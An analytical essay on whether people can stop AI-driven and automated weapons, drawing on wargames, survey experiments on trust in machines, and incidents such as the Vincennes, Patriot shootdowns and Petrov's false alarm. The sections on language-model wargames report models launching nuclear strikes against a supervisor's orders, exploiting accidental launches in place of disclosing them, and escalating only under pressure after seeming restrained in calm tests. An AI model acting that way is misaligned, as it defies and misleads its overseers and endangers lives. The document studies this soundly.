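Keating doesn't explain how a weapon that needed a human order fired without one. A software fault could have bypassed the approval, or a person could have approved a bad recommendation. These would call for different responses, since repairing the software won't help if the operator accepts whatever appears on the screen. Later, on the Lawfare podcast, Keating asked what a human in the loop really means if all of that person's information comes from AI.

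The game can't show whether keeping a human in the loop would have prevented the malfunction, because the malfunction was scripted. This group of well-informed people wanted human approval even after hearing that the system was reliable. But we can't tell from one journalist's account of one session whether any of them would have ordered the system shut down after the shooting.

RAND's players had treated autonomy differently, adjusting it to influence their opponents. One likely reason is that those opponents were live players. In the American version of the Hoover game, chance decides how China behaves after the shooting, so players gain nothing by making a threat more believable. A player facing a live opponent might see more use in a weapon that looks dangerous.

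The players also had different jobs. RAND's players were changing the settings of their forces during a conflict, when they could lose the fight by responding slowly. Keating's group was advising a president about one untested weapon while the two countries were still at peace. Advisers might be blamed for a war if they recommend automatic fire, but probably not if they recommend human approval. RAND also ran its game several years earlier, before most officials had used an AI chatbot and seen it make mistakes.

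With so few sessions, the difference might also come from who took part. But if the opponent is the main reason for it, the caution of Keating's group is weak evidence of what the same people would do when they badly wanted to frighten someone. A designer could test this by letting players in the Hoover game announce their setting to a live opposing team.

### Language models in the experts' seats

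The American military tried replacing players with computer models long before chatbots existed. According to Lamparth and colleagues, this made play look more "rational" and led to more frequent use of nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues ran their own game with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, asking each model to simulate a whole team of experts.

Newer models have long since replaced all three, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The closest match among the three chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The other two managed 10 and 9. In the earlier version of the paper, the older and weaker GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 13 actions and GPT-4 on only 8, so a more capable model wasn't necessarily a more human one. (A "match" here means that the researchers found no statistically significant difference, which is easier to achieve with few human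 teams.)

The models also differed from each other. GPT-3.5 let the AI weapon fire by itself in about 19 more games per hundred than GPT-4, and fired on Chinese vessels in about 23 more. The president's instructions to protect American lives, limit damage and avoid escalation made GPT-3.5 more aggressive than it was when the researchers left them out of the briefing. A human team could also put protecting American lives above avoiding escalation, but a commander would want to know that the model reacts this way before asking it for advice.

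The models simulated human discussions less realistically than human decisions. The imaginary officials each made a short statement, then agreed with one another in what the paper calls "farcical harmony". Telling the models that every team member was a strict pacifist, or that every member was an aggressive sociopath, did not significantly change the team's choices. GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote better discussions than GPT-3.5, so some of this weakness was probably temporary. The lack of disagreement matters because leaders who stopped an attack in time often did so after somebody objected, and a simulated council that always agrees won't produce an objection.

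The experts' first decisions partly predicted their second. Lamparth and colleagues estimated that a team that had chosen aggressive orders before the misfire had a 0.94 probability of acting aggressively after it, compared with 0.65 for a team that had chosen restrained orders. For the three models, the probability of aggression after early restraint ranged from 0.73 to 0.86, so early restraint was a weaker sign of later restraint in the models than in people. These numbers depend heavily on labels that the researchers call subjective. Among the responses to the misfire, they counted only diplomacy and economic incentives as de-escalation, and they counted gathering foreign intelligence as aggression.

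Later comparisons with people also had mixed results. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with human results in four crisis simulations based on real events. The models' choices were similar to people's in the opening rounds but then diverged. Their stated reasons were mostly about stability, coordination and reducing risk, and seldom about how to beat an adversary.

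An AI that seems peaceful may encourage an opponent to act aggressively. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024) compared an American security council led by AI with one led by people. The players on the Chinese side were more willing to move aggressively against the AI-led council, apparently because they thought it wanted to avoid confrontation. These players were Americans imagining how China would think, so real Chinese officials might have read the same behaviour differently.

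### Payne's nuclear crises

Other researchers have let models play against each other without people. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises two such studies. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues put five models in charge of imaginary countries. All five tended to escalate, and occasionally they suddenly became extremely violent. In 2025, Xu and colleagues tested twelve newer models and found that some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. A leader could hardly count on stopping a weapon controlled by such a model unless the weapon also had a separate stop circuit.

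The most discussed study of this kind is *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers, with two leaders in each game. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model first assessed the situation and predicted what its opponent would do. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored the actions, with 0 for a return to the starting position and 1,000 for all-out war, but showed the models only the descriptions.

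At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are intended for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. The university's announcement, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, describes the 95% as threats. In 76% of games, at least one side reached the level of threatening a strategic nuclear attack.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic attack | All-out nuclear war |
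|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These percentages are less precise than they look, because each model appeared only 14 times, counting both sides of the game it played against itself. Gemini's 7% is a single game, and GPT-5.2's 14% is two.

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times by accident. Payne had programmed the game to occasionally replace a model's chosen action with a more violent one, to represent a technical failure, a misunderstanding or an unauthorised attack. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and a wider nuclear campaign in the other, and the game replaced each with all-out war. Gemini reached all-out war once, by choice.

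Such accidents happened in 86% of the games, and only the side that had one knew it was accidental. A human government whose drones had fired by mistake would often have good reason to say so quickly, but the models sometimes tried to take advantage of the accident instead. After one accident, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might now think it willing to "escalate unpredictably", and Gemini planned to use the same impression to hold on to territory.

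In all 21 games, no model used any of the eight actions that ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up about 7% of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further under time pressure. It was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four against the other models. When there was a deadline, it won six of eight games, and its typical peak of escalation rose from 175 on Payne's scale, just above nuclear signalling, to 900, beyond a threat of strategic attack. Payne suggests that its training had rewarded harmless-sounding answers, which left it restrained until defeat looked certain. A military model that is restrained when tested in calm conditions may therefore escalate in a war that is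 going badly.

Payne's game had no human players, so it shows only that the models used nuclear weapons far more readily than governments have since 1945, not that they were more aggressive than people would have been under the same rules. Payne adds that the historical record is short and that no great-power crisis in it has ended in nuclear use. Human restraint may be weaker than it appears, because nobody has seen it tested under the worst conditions.

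### A larger test with newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated Payne's tournament with newer models. The closest later test is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which includes GPT-5.2 again, along with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and five others. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation in a crisis. Varying the countries and wording turned these into 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

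The models recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of the escalation answers. They recommended threatening to use them in 8–22% of answers, depending on the model.

This result differs from Payne's partly because the two studies measure different things. Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted games with at least one nuclear use. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides made about 32 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be 1 − 0.98³², or about 48%. That would explain much of the gap, but not all of it. The decisions in a game also aren't independent, since one side's attack makes the other's more likely, which can't happen when a question is answered only once.

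The models' answers also varied between attempts. All five attempts agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some attempts and something non-nuclear in others. An official who asked such a model the same question twice might get different advice. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

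The models' choices depended heavily on which country they were advising. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time for North Korea and about 10% of the time for the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in the countries' nuclear policies. Adding sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and mentioned a possible strategic nuclear strike had less effect. It increased the rate by about eight percentage points for DeepSeek and about four for GPT-5.2 and GLM.

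### What the model games measure

League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, doubt that the models have a built-in tendency to escalate. They put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own aims and avoided war, though they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave one side tactical nuclear weapons, and the players still found a way out of the conflict. The game turned nuclear only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

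This seriously challenges the earlier results, though it rests on a few runs of each version. League and Dawson also let their players write their own moves, whereas Payne's players chose from a list. League and Dawson admit they don't know which difference mattered.

Panda and Reddie think the more likely cause is the text models are trained on. Much of the published writing on nuclear strategy is about threats and resolve, and much less is about ending a nuclear war or accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because a deterrent has to be believable, while the doubts officials express in private seldom reach the training data. A model could therefore learn to imitate leaders' public boldness without their private doubts.

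Payne's own games suggest that neither the rules of the game nor a model's fixed disposition is enough by itself to explain how far the model escalates. In one scenario about the credibility of an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude and Gemini escalated to threatening strategic attack within 16 turns. The rules were the same in both games, so they can't explain that difference. But GPT-5.2 also behaved very differently from one scenario to another, which a fixed disposition can't explain.

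The prompts probably contributed too. Payne told the models that one of the leaders was unpredictable, and one scenario included the warning that the opportunity "may not come again". A model that then acts unpredictably and seizes the opportunity may only be following its role. Payne also acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the effect of time pressure can't be fully separated from the effect of the story. But armies also write instructions that stress urgency and winning, so escalation caused by such prompts is still a concern.

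Small samples are easier to fix, since a computer can play hundreds of games in the time experts need for one. The think tank RUSI argues in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* that governments would have narrower evidence and fewer cases if they refused to use AI for this kind of analysis. But League and Dawson point out that repetition doesn't remove a bias a model brings to every game. They also found that in a set of games about Napoleon, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened, as if the model were reproducing the historical record.

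Panda and Reddie call it a "category error" to use games played only by models to study how people would fight a war. They are right when the aim is to predict whether a president would stop a weapon. However, League and Dawson reply that people and AI will increasingly make such decisions together, in which case the models' behaviour is worth studying for its own sake. They propose starting with a few hundred games that use one fixed version of one model in one crisis, changing only whether the players have an assigned goal and whether they choose from a list.

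## Survey experiments on trust in machines and on automated threats

Even a large wargame has only a few dozen teams, so a real effect can be hard to distinguish from chance. A survey experiment requires less of each participant but can include thousands. Participants all read nearly the same scenario, and researchers randomly assign the versions. In one version a human analyst might identify a target, while in another an AI system does. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so a large difference in their answers probably comes from what changed between versions.

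Researchers can also show each person several versions in turn. This requires fewer people, which helps when surveying busy politicians, but respondents can see what has changed between versions and may adjust their answers to look consistent.

### A nuclear threat to Britain

Schwartz and Horowitz used both methods to test Schelling's idea that a government makes a threat more believable by giving up control over it. Their scenario takes place in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against the Russian forces there. The threat is vague at first, and Putin adds only that Russian radar and satellites could detect such an attack.

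Respondents then read a more explicit threat that Russia will immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO crosses the line. In the non-automated version, Putin makes the final decision. In the automated version, an AI system launches the weapon as soon as Russia's sensors detect the NATO attack. British and American intelligence agencies also confirm that Russia has turned the system on.

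Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed 800 members of the British public in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024, and 117 members of parliament (MPs) in October 2024. In the first survey, they told respondents explicitly that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. They dropped that sentence from the later surveys because a real system might well include an override. Each member of the public read one of the two explicit threats. The MPs were too few to divide into groups, so each read both threats, in random order.

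The explicit threats had more effect than the vague one. In the first survey, 35% of the public thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied the vague threat, compared with 56% for the explicit threats. Support for defying Putin fell from 54% to 45%. MPs' average estimate of the chance of nuclear use rose from about 34% to about 39%. But everyone read the vague threat first, so part of the change could come from reading a second, more alarming story.

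The comparison between the automated and non-automated threats avoids that problem, but its results are less consistent.

| Effect of automating the explicit threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that Russia would carry it out | Higher, by 12 points | Higher | No clear difference |
| Willingness to back down | Higher | No clear difference | Higher |
| Expected risk of an accidental launch | Higher, by 13 points | Higher | No clear difference |

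In the first survey, automation also raised the share of people strongly opposed to defying Putin from 10.9% to 20%. The MPs put the chance that the threat would end in nuclear use at 38.5% without automation and 39.1% with it. But their support for defying the automated threat was about nine percentage points lower, a difference of roughly ten MPs.

Oddly, the MPs were more willing to give in to the automated threat even though they didn't find it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for the machine, which nobody can bargain with, and that some preferred to avoid the worst outcome. The MPs may also have thought that voters would more readily forgive them for backing down from a machine.

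The result could also be partly due to chance. Automation moved the average MP by only 0.18 points on a seven-point scale of willingness to back down. If automation made no difference, a shift at least that large would appear about 4% of the time. But the MPs answered three questions about each threat, and the chance that at least one of three independent comparisons would show a result that strong is 1 − 0.96³, or about 11%.

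The public and the MPs also disagreed about accidents. The public thought the automated system was more likely to launch by mistake when NATO had not crossed the line. The MPs put this risk at 28% with automation and 26% without, a difference too small to mean much. Schwartz and Horowitz think politicians may have more faith than the public in the testing a government would do before using such a system. A head of government with the same faith might be slower to suspect a fault once the system was running.

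### Whether an opponent expects an override

The public's answers suggest that an opponent may not count on an override. Respondents in the second survey could have assumed that Putin would still be able to cancel the launch, but on average they thought the automated threat was more likely to end in nuclear use than the threat that left people in charge.

Respondents didn't necessarily take the automation literally, and the MPs clearly did not. If the machine worked perfectly and nobody could override it, the chance of a launch after a NATO attack would be 100%. The MPs put it at 39%, so they thought it more likely than not that something would prevent the launch. They might have expected an override, a malfunction or a bluff that had fooled the intelligence agencies, but they weren't asked which.

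In the earlier blockade calculation, *q* was the chance that a threatened response would not come because the leader stopped it. If *q* instead covers every reason the response might not come, the MPs' answers imply a *q* of about 0.61 for both explicit threats and about 0.66 for the vague one. With the invented payoffs in that calculation, a nuclear threat deters unless *q* is above 0.90, so all three threats should have been enough. But 45% of the public in the first survey still supported defying an explicit threat. One likely reason is that NATO had promised to defend Estonia, and the blockade calculation did not include the harm of breaking such a promise by backing down.

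An opponent may therefore attack even when a leader has automated a threat in the hope of never having to carry it out. If the system has an override, the leader then has minutes or less to decide whether to use it.

### Identifying aircraft with a machine's help

Leaders and their staff also have to judge advice from their own machines. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how readily people defer to such advice. They surveyed 9,000 adults, about 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States.

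Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy, using the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and respondents could keep or change their own. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had finished extensive testing and training, and whether its advice was correct.

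People switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. That figure seems to include rounds in which the adviser agreed with them, so they probably switched in more than 23% of the rounds in which it disagreed.

Deference to AI rose and then fell as people's background in AI increased. Horowitz and Kahn measured background by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25% for those with a moderate amount and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. However, the estimate for people with the most background is based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

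Switching answers wasn't always a mistake, since the adviser was sometimes right. The average respondent got 2.65 of the five practice rounds correct, barely better than tossing a coin, and someone who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice. People who got every practice round right switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. Some of what looks like automation bias is therefore a sensible response to being bad at recognising aircraft.

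Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey aged 25 or under who had attended university. In the easier rounds, respondents could check the advice against what they saw. When the AI was wrong in those rounds, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjustment for other differences between the groups. The paper also gives lower figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, apparently because their totals include rounds with correct advice. The cadets paid more attention to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested than to whether it was a person or a machine.

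This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that military training caused the difference. The cadets were better at the task to begin with, getting 77% of the practice rounds right compared with 52% for the public. They also took the survey in 2025, three years after the public, when people were much more used to AI. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and background in AI and still found a gap, but they acknowledge they can't prove its cause.

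They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make excessive distrust far more common than excessive trust. That figure is doubtful because it apparently counts cadets as rejecting correct advice even when they were right, heard the AI agree and kept their answer. For the cadets, it comes from 516 rounds, but they had only about 519 easy rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 0.44), so the 516 must include nearly all the rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer.

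A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more errors of automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator or a president might therefore find a weapon with an excellent record the hardest to doubt when it fails.

### Officers and experts who distrust AI

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), the largest recent experiment on soldiers, found the opposite of automation bias. It tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel with a replica of an AI system that armed forces use to help choose targets. The abstract, reproduced in security expert Bruce Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes strong evidence of algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a machine's advice even when it deserves trust. The aversion was strongest when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.

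Yahli Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI. Giving participants more detail closed the gap. They may have been judging each target on its merits, but a detailed explanation can also make a bad target look convincing. Shereshevsky warns that this is one study with clear limitations.

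*Algorithms and Influence* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022) found similar caution among American security experts, who were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. An adviser who is unsure of a machine's analysis might well want to wait for a human to confirm it.

Their second experiment concerned a rival's weapon that accidentally killed American troops. The experts thought the accident deserved retaliation more if the weapon used AI than if only human operators were involved. This weakens the idea Leys raised that blaming a malfunction can help governments back away from a fight. If a leader's drones kill foreign soldiers by mistake, blaming a malfunction may make the other side angrier. The leader therefore has a reason to ground the rest of the fleet quickly, before asking anyone to believe it was an accident.

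Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, examined what makes officers trust AI. In October 2023, senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges rated their trust in imaginary AI systems used in a large war. Nine features varied at random, including the system's purpose, precision, degree of autonomy, the number of civilian casualties and who regulated it. Trust was higher when the system was not for killing, when people kept some control and when international rules governed its use. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise.

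In the Hoover wargame about a carrier group near Taiwan, by contrast, the AI weapon's accuracy had no clear effect on what the players recommended. One possible reason is that Lushenko's officers rated several systems in a row and could compare them, while each wargame team heard a single accuracy figure. A president would also hear a single figure, and might not know whether 85% accuracy is good unless an adviser mentions that another weapon is 99% accurate.

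The experiments reached different conclusions about whether people trust AI too much or too little, but they also gave participants different tasks. Misidentifying an aircraft in an online survey has no real consequences, while approving a strike that may kill civilians is unpleasant even to imagine. Horowitz and Kahn cite research showing that people become more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise, and the Israeli results fit that pattern. If the pattern holds for heads of government, a president would be more sceptical of a machine's advice than the respondents in the aircraft task were.

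### From a questionnaire to a head of government

None of the respondents was a head of government, though the MPs came closest. Members of the public often respond to such experiments much as politicians and officials do. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a review of 162 paired results, in which the effect had the same direction in both groups more than 98% of the time. But other researchers have found larger gaps on nuclear questions, and Schwartz and Horowitz found some themselves.

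A questionnaire also can't reproduce what a leader stands to lose. The West Point cadets received bonus points worth 0.1% of their course for finishing the survey, whether or not they identified the aircraft correctly. A president who misjudges a machine could start a war or lose office. Fear of those outcomes might make a leader check the machine's output more carefully, or it might make them follow the machine to have something to blame.

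A head of government seldom sees the raw output of a targeting system and usually hears a summary from an adviser who has already decided whether to believe it. A president sceptical of such systems could therefore follow one unknowingly because an analyst several levels below had accepted its output. Kahn and colleagues add that a military could, through its own procedures, instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than it deserves. Training individuals to resist automation bias wouldn't correct those procedures.

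Good advisers can also slow a decision by asking questions. In an exercise about a crisis over Taiwan, the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, offered experts an imaginary AI assistant that could suggest military actions and explain their likely consequences. The experts immediately wanted to know more about it. Their questions were reasonable, but answering them would take time, and a leader who wants to stop a drone already in flight may have only a few minutes.

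Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, worry more about deference. They argue that leaders may mistake an AI system's fluent output for careful reasoning and hand over decisions about going to war. Their argument covers both AI that advises leaders and automated defences that could start a war without them. The experiments on trust mostly concern the advisory kind, where nothing happens until a person agrees.

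The experiments provide limited evidence about whether people would stop a machine. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which people act on a machine's bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Kahn and colleagues say that their experiment could test only errors of commission, because respondents could change their answers only after receiving advice. Failing to stop a weapon is closer to an error of omission, since the weapon may report that everything is normal while it attacks the wrong people.

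Distrust also has different effects in the two situations. An Israeli officer who doubted the AI's target could keep it safe by refusing to approve the strike, but a president who doubts a drone swarm already in action protects nobody until he orders it to stop. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite shows that people blame others less for harmful inaction than for equally harmful action, which gives a leader another reason to hesitate. If the president halts the swarm and the enemy breaks through, the decision will clearly have been his, whereas he can blame the machine if it hits a hospital while he waits for a better report.

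## How people have supervised automated weapons in real wars

Crews have been able to stop automated weapons in combat since at least the 1980s, and accidents since then show how some crews used that ability. The machines involved included weapons and systems that only gave advice or warnings.

### The Vincennes and the airliner

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's Aegis system, which connects its radar, computers and missiles, began tracking the airliner. The crew shot it down about seven minutes after take-off, killing all 290 people on board.

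Aegis can fire by itself, but people made the decision that day, and the computer's data was more accurate than the crew's reports. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, recovered the ship's data tapes, which showed an aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian identification code. Crew members had reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. One of them had picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The investigators concluded that others then interpreted what they saw to fit the attack they expected, an error the investigators called "scenario fulfillment".

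The large screens in front of Captain Will Rogers did not show the aircraft's altitude, so a crew member had to read it from a small console and compare several readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. Rogers had less than four minutes to decide after he first heard of a possible threat, and the aircraft did not answer the ship's radio warnings. The captain of a nearby frigate, the *Sides*, had judged the same aircraft harmless.

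This is almost the reverse of automation bias, since the crew would have done better to trust the machine. A fully automatic ship might still have fired, depending on its rules for an aircraft that flies towards a warship and doesn't respond to warnings.

President Reagan learned of the attack too late to affect it. He expressed regret but also called the attack "a proper defensive action", and American warships stayed in the Gulf.

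### Patriot and the Tornado

The US Army's Patriot system, which shoots down aircraft and missiles, has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless the operator stops it, and the operator can still abort the missile in flight. *Patriot Wars*, by Hawley (2017), who worked with the system for more than 35 years as an Army psychologist, traces the logic of the automatic mode to Safeguard. That system was designed to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost anything on the radar would have been hostile. Patriot works in lower and much busier skies, and Hawley warned the Army in 1992 that automatic operation there would lead to trouble.

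On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and it appeared to be heading straight for the battery. US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed a failure in the Tornado's transponder, which identifies an aircraft as friendly by answering a coded radio query. According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), Central Command's investigators found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules of engagement.

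The crew had 60 seconds to decide, according to a report in The Times reproduced by the AI Incident Database. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that three minutes passed between the classification and the aircraft's destruction, with a second attempt to get an answer from the transponder in between. The two figures may cover different parts of the same event. Either would be too short for a head of government to intervene, and the time was too short for this crew to find out what the rest of the coalition knew about the aircraft.

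The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone", with weak links even to its own battalion headquarters. It also found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach would have made sense under a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriot engaged 9 enemy missiles in a month when coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights.

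A system that seldom makes mistakes can still be dangerous. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in the war, or one for every 20,500 flights. But it fired on only 11 targets in all, so 18% of them were friendly, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

### A safeguard that failed

After the Tornado's loss, commanders told the Patriot batteries to put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode and track targets, but it could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready again. This let people take a second look at each target while keeping the machine's speed.

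It failed within two weeks. On 2 April, interference between radars produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a missile that didn't exist, hit a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed its pilot.

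Central Command concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken a Navy jet for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer because there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley thinks this was hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

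The stop channel was working that day, but people failed to use it because they misunderstood what the machine would do next. A president's order could go wrong in the same way. The software might respond to an instruction to "stand by" or "prepare to resume" differently from how leaders in the capital intended.

Hawley doubts that better operators alone could solve this. A general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and people are bad at staying alert for that minute. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even with someone at the controls.

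### The halt after the F/A-18

The response to the F/A-18's loss was much stronger. The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without specific permission for each shot, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile usually arrives too quickly for a unit to get that permission. Hawley says the restriction essentially took Patriot out of the fight. CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), by Paul Scharre, also says the military effectively took the system offline for the rest of the invasion.

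Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other* gives a milder account. It reports that commanders barred crews from using fully automatic modes and told pilots to rely on a different identification signal. The two accounts could both be true. In each, commanders stopped letting Patriot fire by itself, and it launched nothing more during the invasion.

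This is the clearest known case of people halting an automated weapon during a war because of what it had done. Commanders halted the weapon while the rest of the campaign went on, and none of these accounts describes President George W. Bush as taking part in the decision. A head of government who worries that stopping a machine means losing the war may also be able to halt one weapon and keep fighting.

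Several things made the halt easier than it might be elsewhere. The dead were American and British, so the commanders' own pilots were in danger as long as Patriot kept firing. The orders went to people at consoles, over links that no enemy was jamming. The halt also did little harm, because Baghdad fell a week later and Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so any further alarms would have been false.

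Commanders could have regretted the same order if Iraq had kept firing. Patriot had engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Scharre considers the loss of trust even worse than the shootdowns.

The Army's lessons were about how operators used the Patriot missile system. A July 2003 briefing recommended running it manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications and added more checks before firing. Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and the Air Force still held the authority for any Patriot shot.

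### Petrov's false alarm

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for the satellites that watched for American missile launches. The system, which could only warn, reported one missile and then four more. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 27* records that Petrov correctly identified the alert as false.

Petrov later explained that a real American attack would have involved far more than five missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new, and ground radars had not confirmed the launch. He told his superiors that the alert was false before he could be sure. Investigators traced the signals to sunlight reflecting off clouds.

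Petrov could not launch missiles himself, so he did not single-handedly stop a nuclear attack. If he had passed the warning on as real, his superiors, and finally the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, would have had to decide what to do. They might have doubted it too. But because of Petrov's judgement, Andropov never had to make that decision within a few minutes.

Petrov had little more time than the Patriot crews, but no weapon would fire while he hesitated, whereas a Patriot battery in automatic mode could fire while its crew was still deciding. He also had reason to doubt the alarm, because an attack with only five missiles made no sense. The Patriot crews had no similar reason for doubt when they saw a single aircraft flying towards their battery.

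### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

Israel has used AI systems to recommend targets in Gaza since the war there began in October 2023. A system called the Gospel recommends buildings, and another called Lavender rates people by how closely their data resembles that of known militants.

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli army's Lavender system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was male. According to the magazine, the army had checked a sample of several hundred names early in the war, found the system right about 90% of the time and then approved its wide use.

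The army disputes much of this. It says Lavender is a database for comparing intelligence sources and that analysts must examine every target independently.

If the magazine's figures are right, an officer who spent 20 seconds on each target could approve 180 in an hour, about 18 of whom would not be militants. Checking that a target was male would catch few of those errors, because most of the people wrongly marked would be men. The officer could refuse any strike, but he had little chance of finding a reason to in that time.

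No public report shows an Israeli leader suspending either system because of its mistakes. The commanders who approved Lavender apparently accepted a known error rate, so individual errors of that kind would not have surprised them. A leader is more likely to intervene when a machine performs worse than its tests predicted.

### Drones over Ukraine and Russia

With many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine, a pilot steers by video and marks a target, then software keeps the drone pointed at it for the last few hundred metres, even if jamming cuts the link. Nobody can change the decision during that final stretch. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to around 70–80%. An improvement that large gives commanders little reason to switch the guidance off.

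American policy would call a drone semi-autonomous if its pilot chose the target, even if the drone can finish the attack after losing its link to the pilot. The pilot can call off the attack only until the link fails. After that, the pilot may not see a child run up to the target vehicle.

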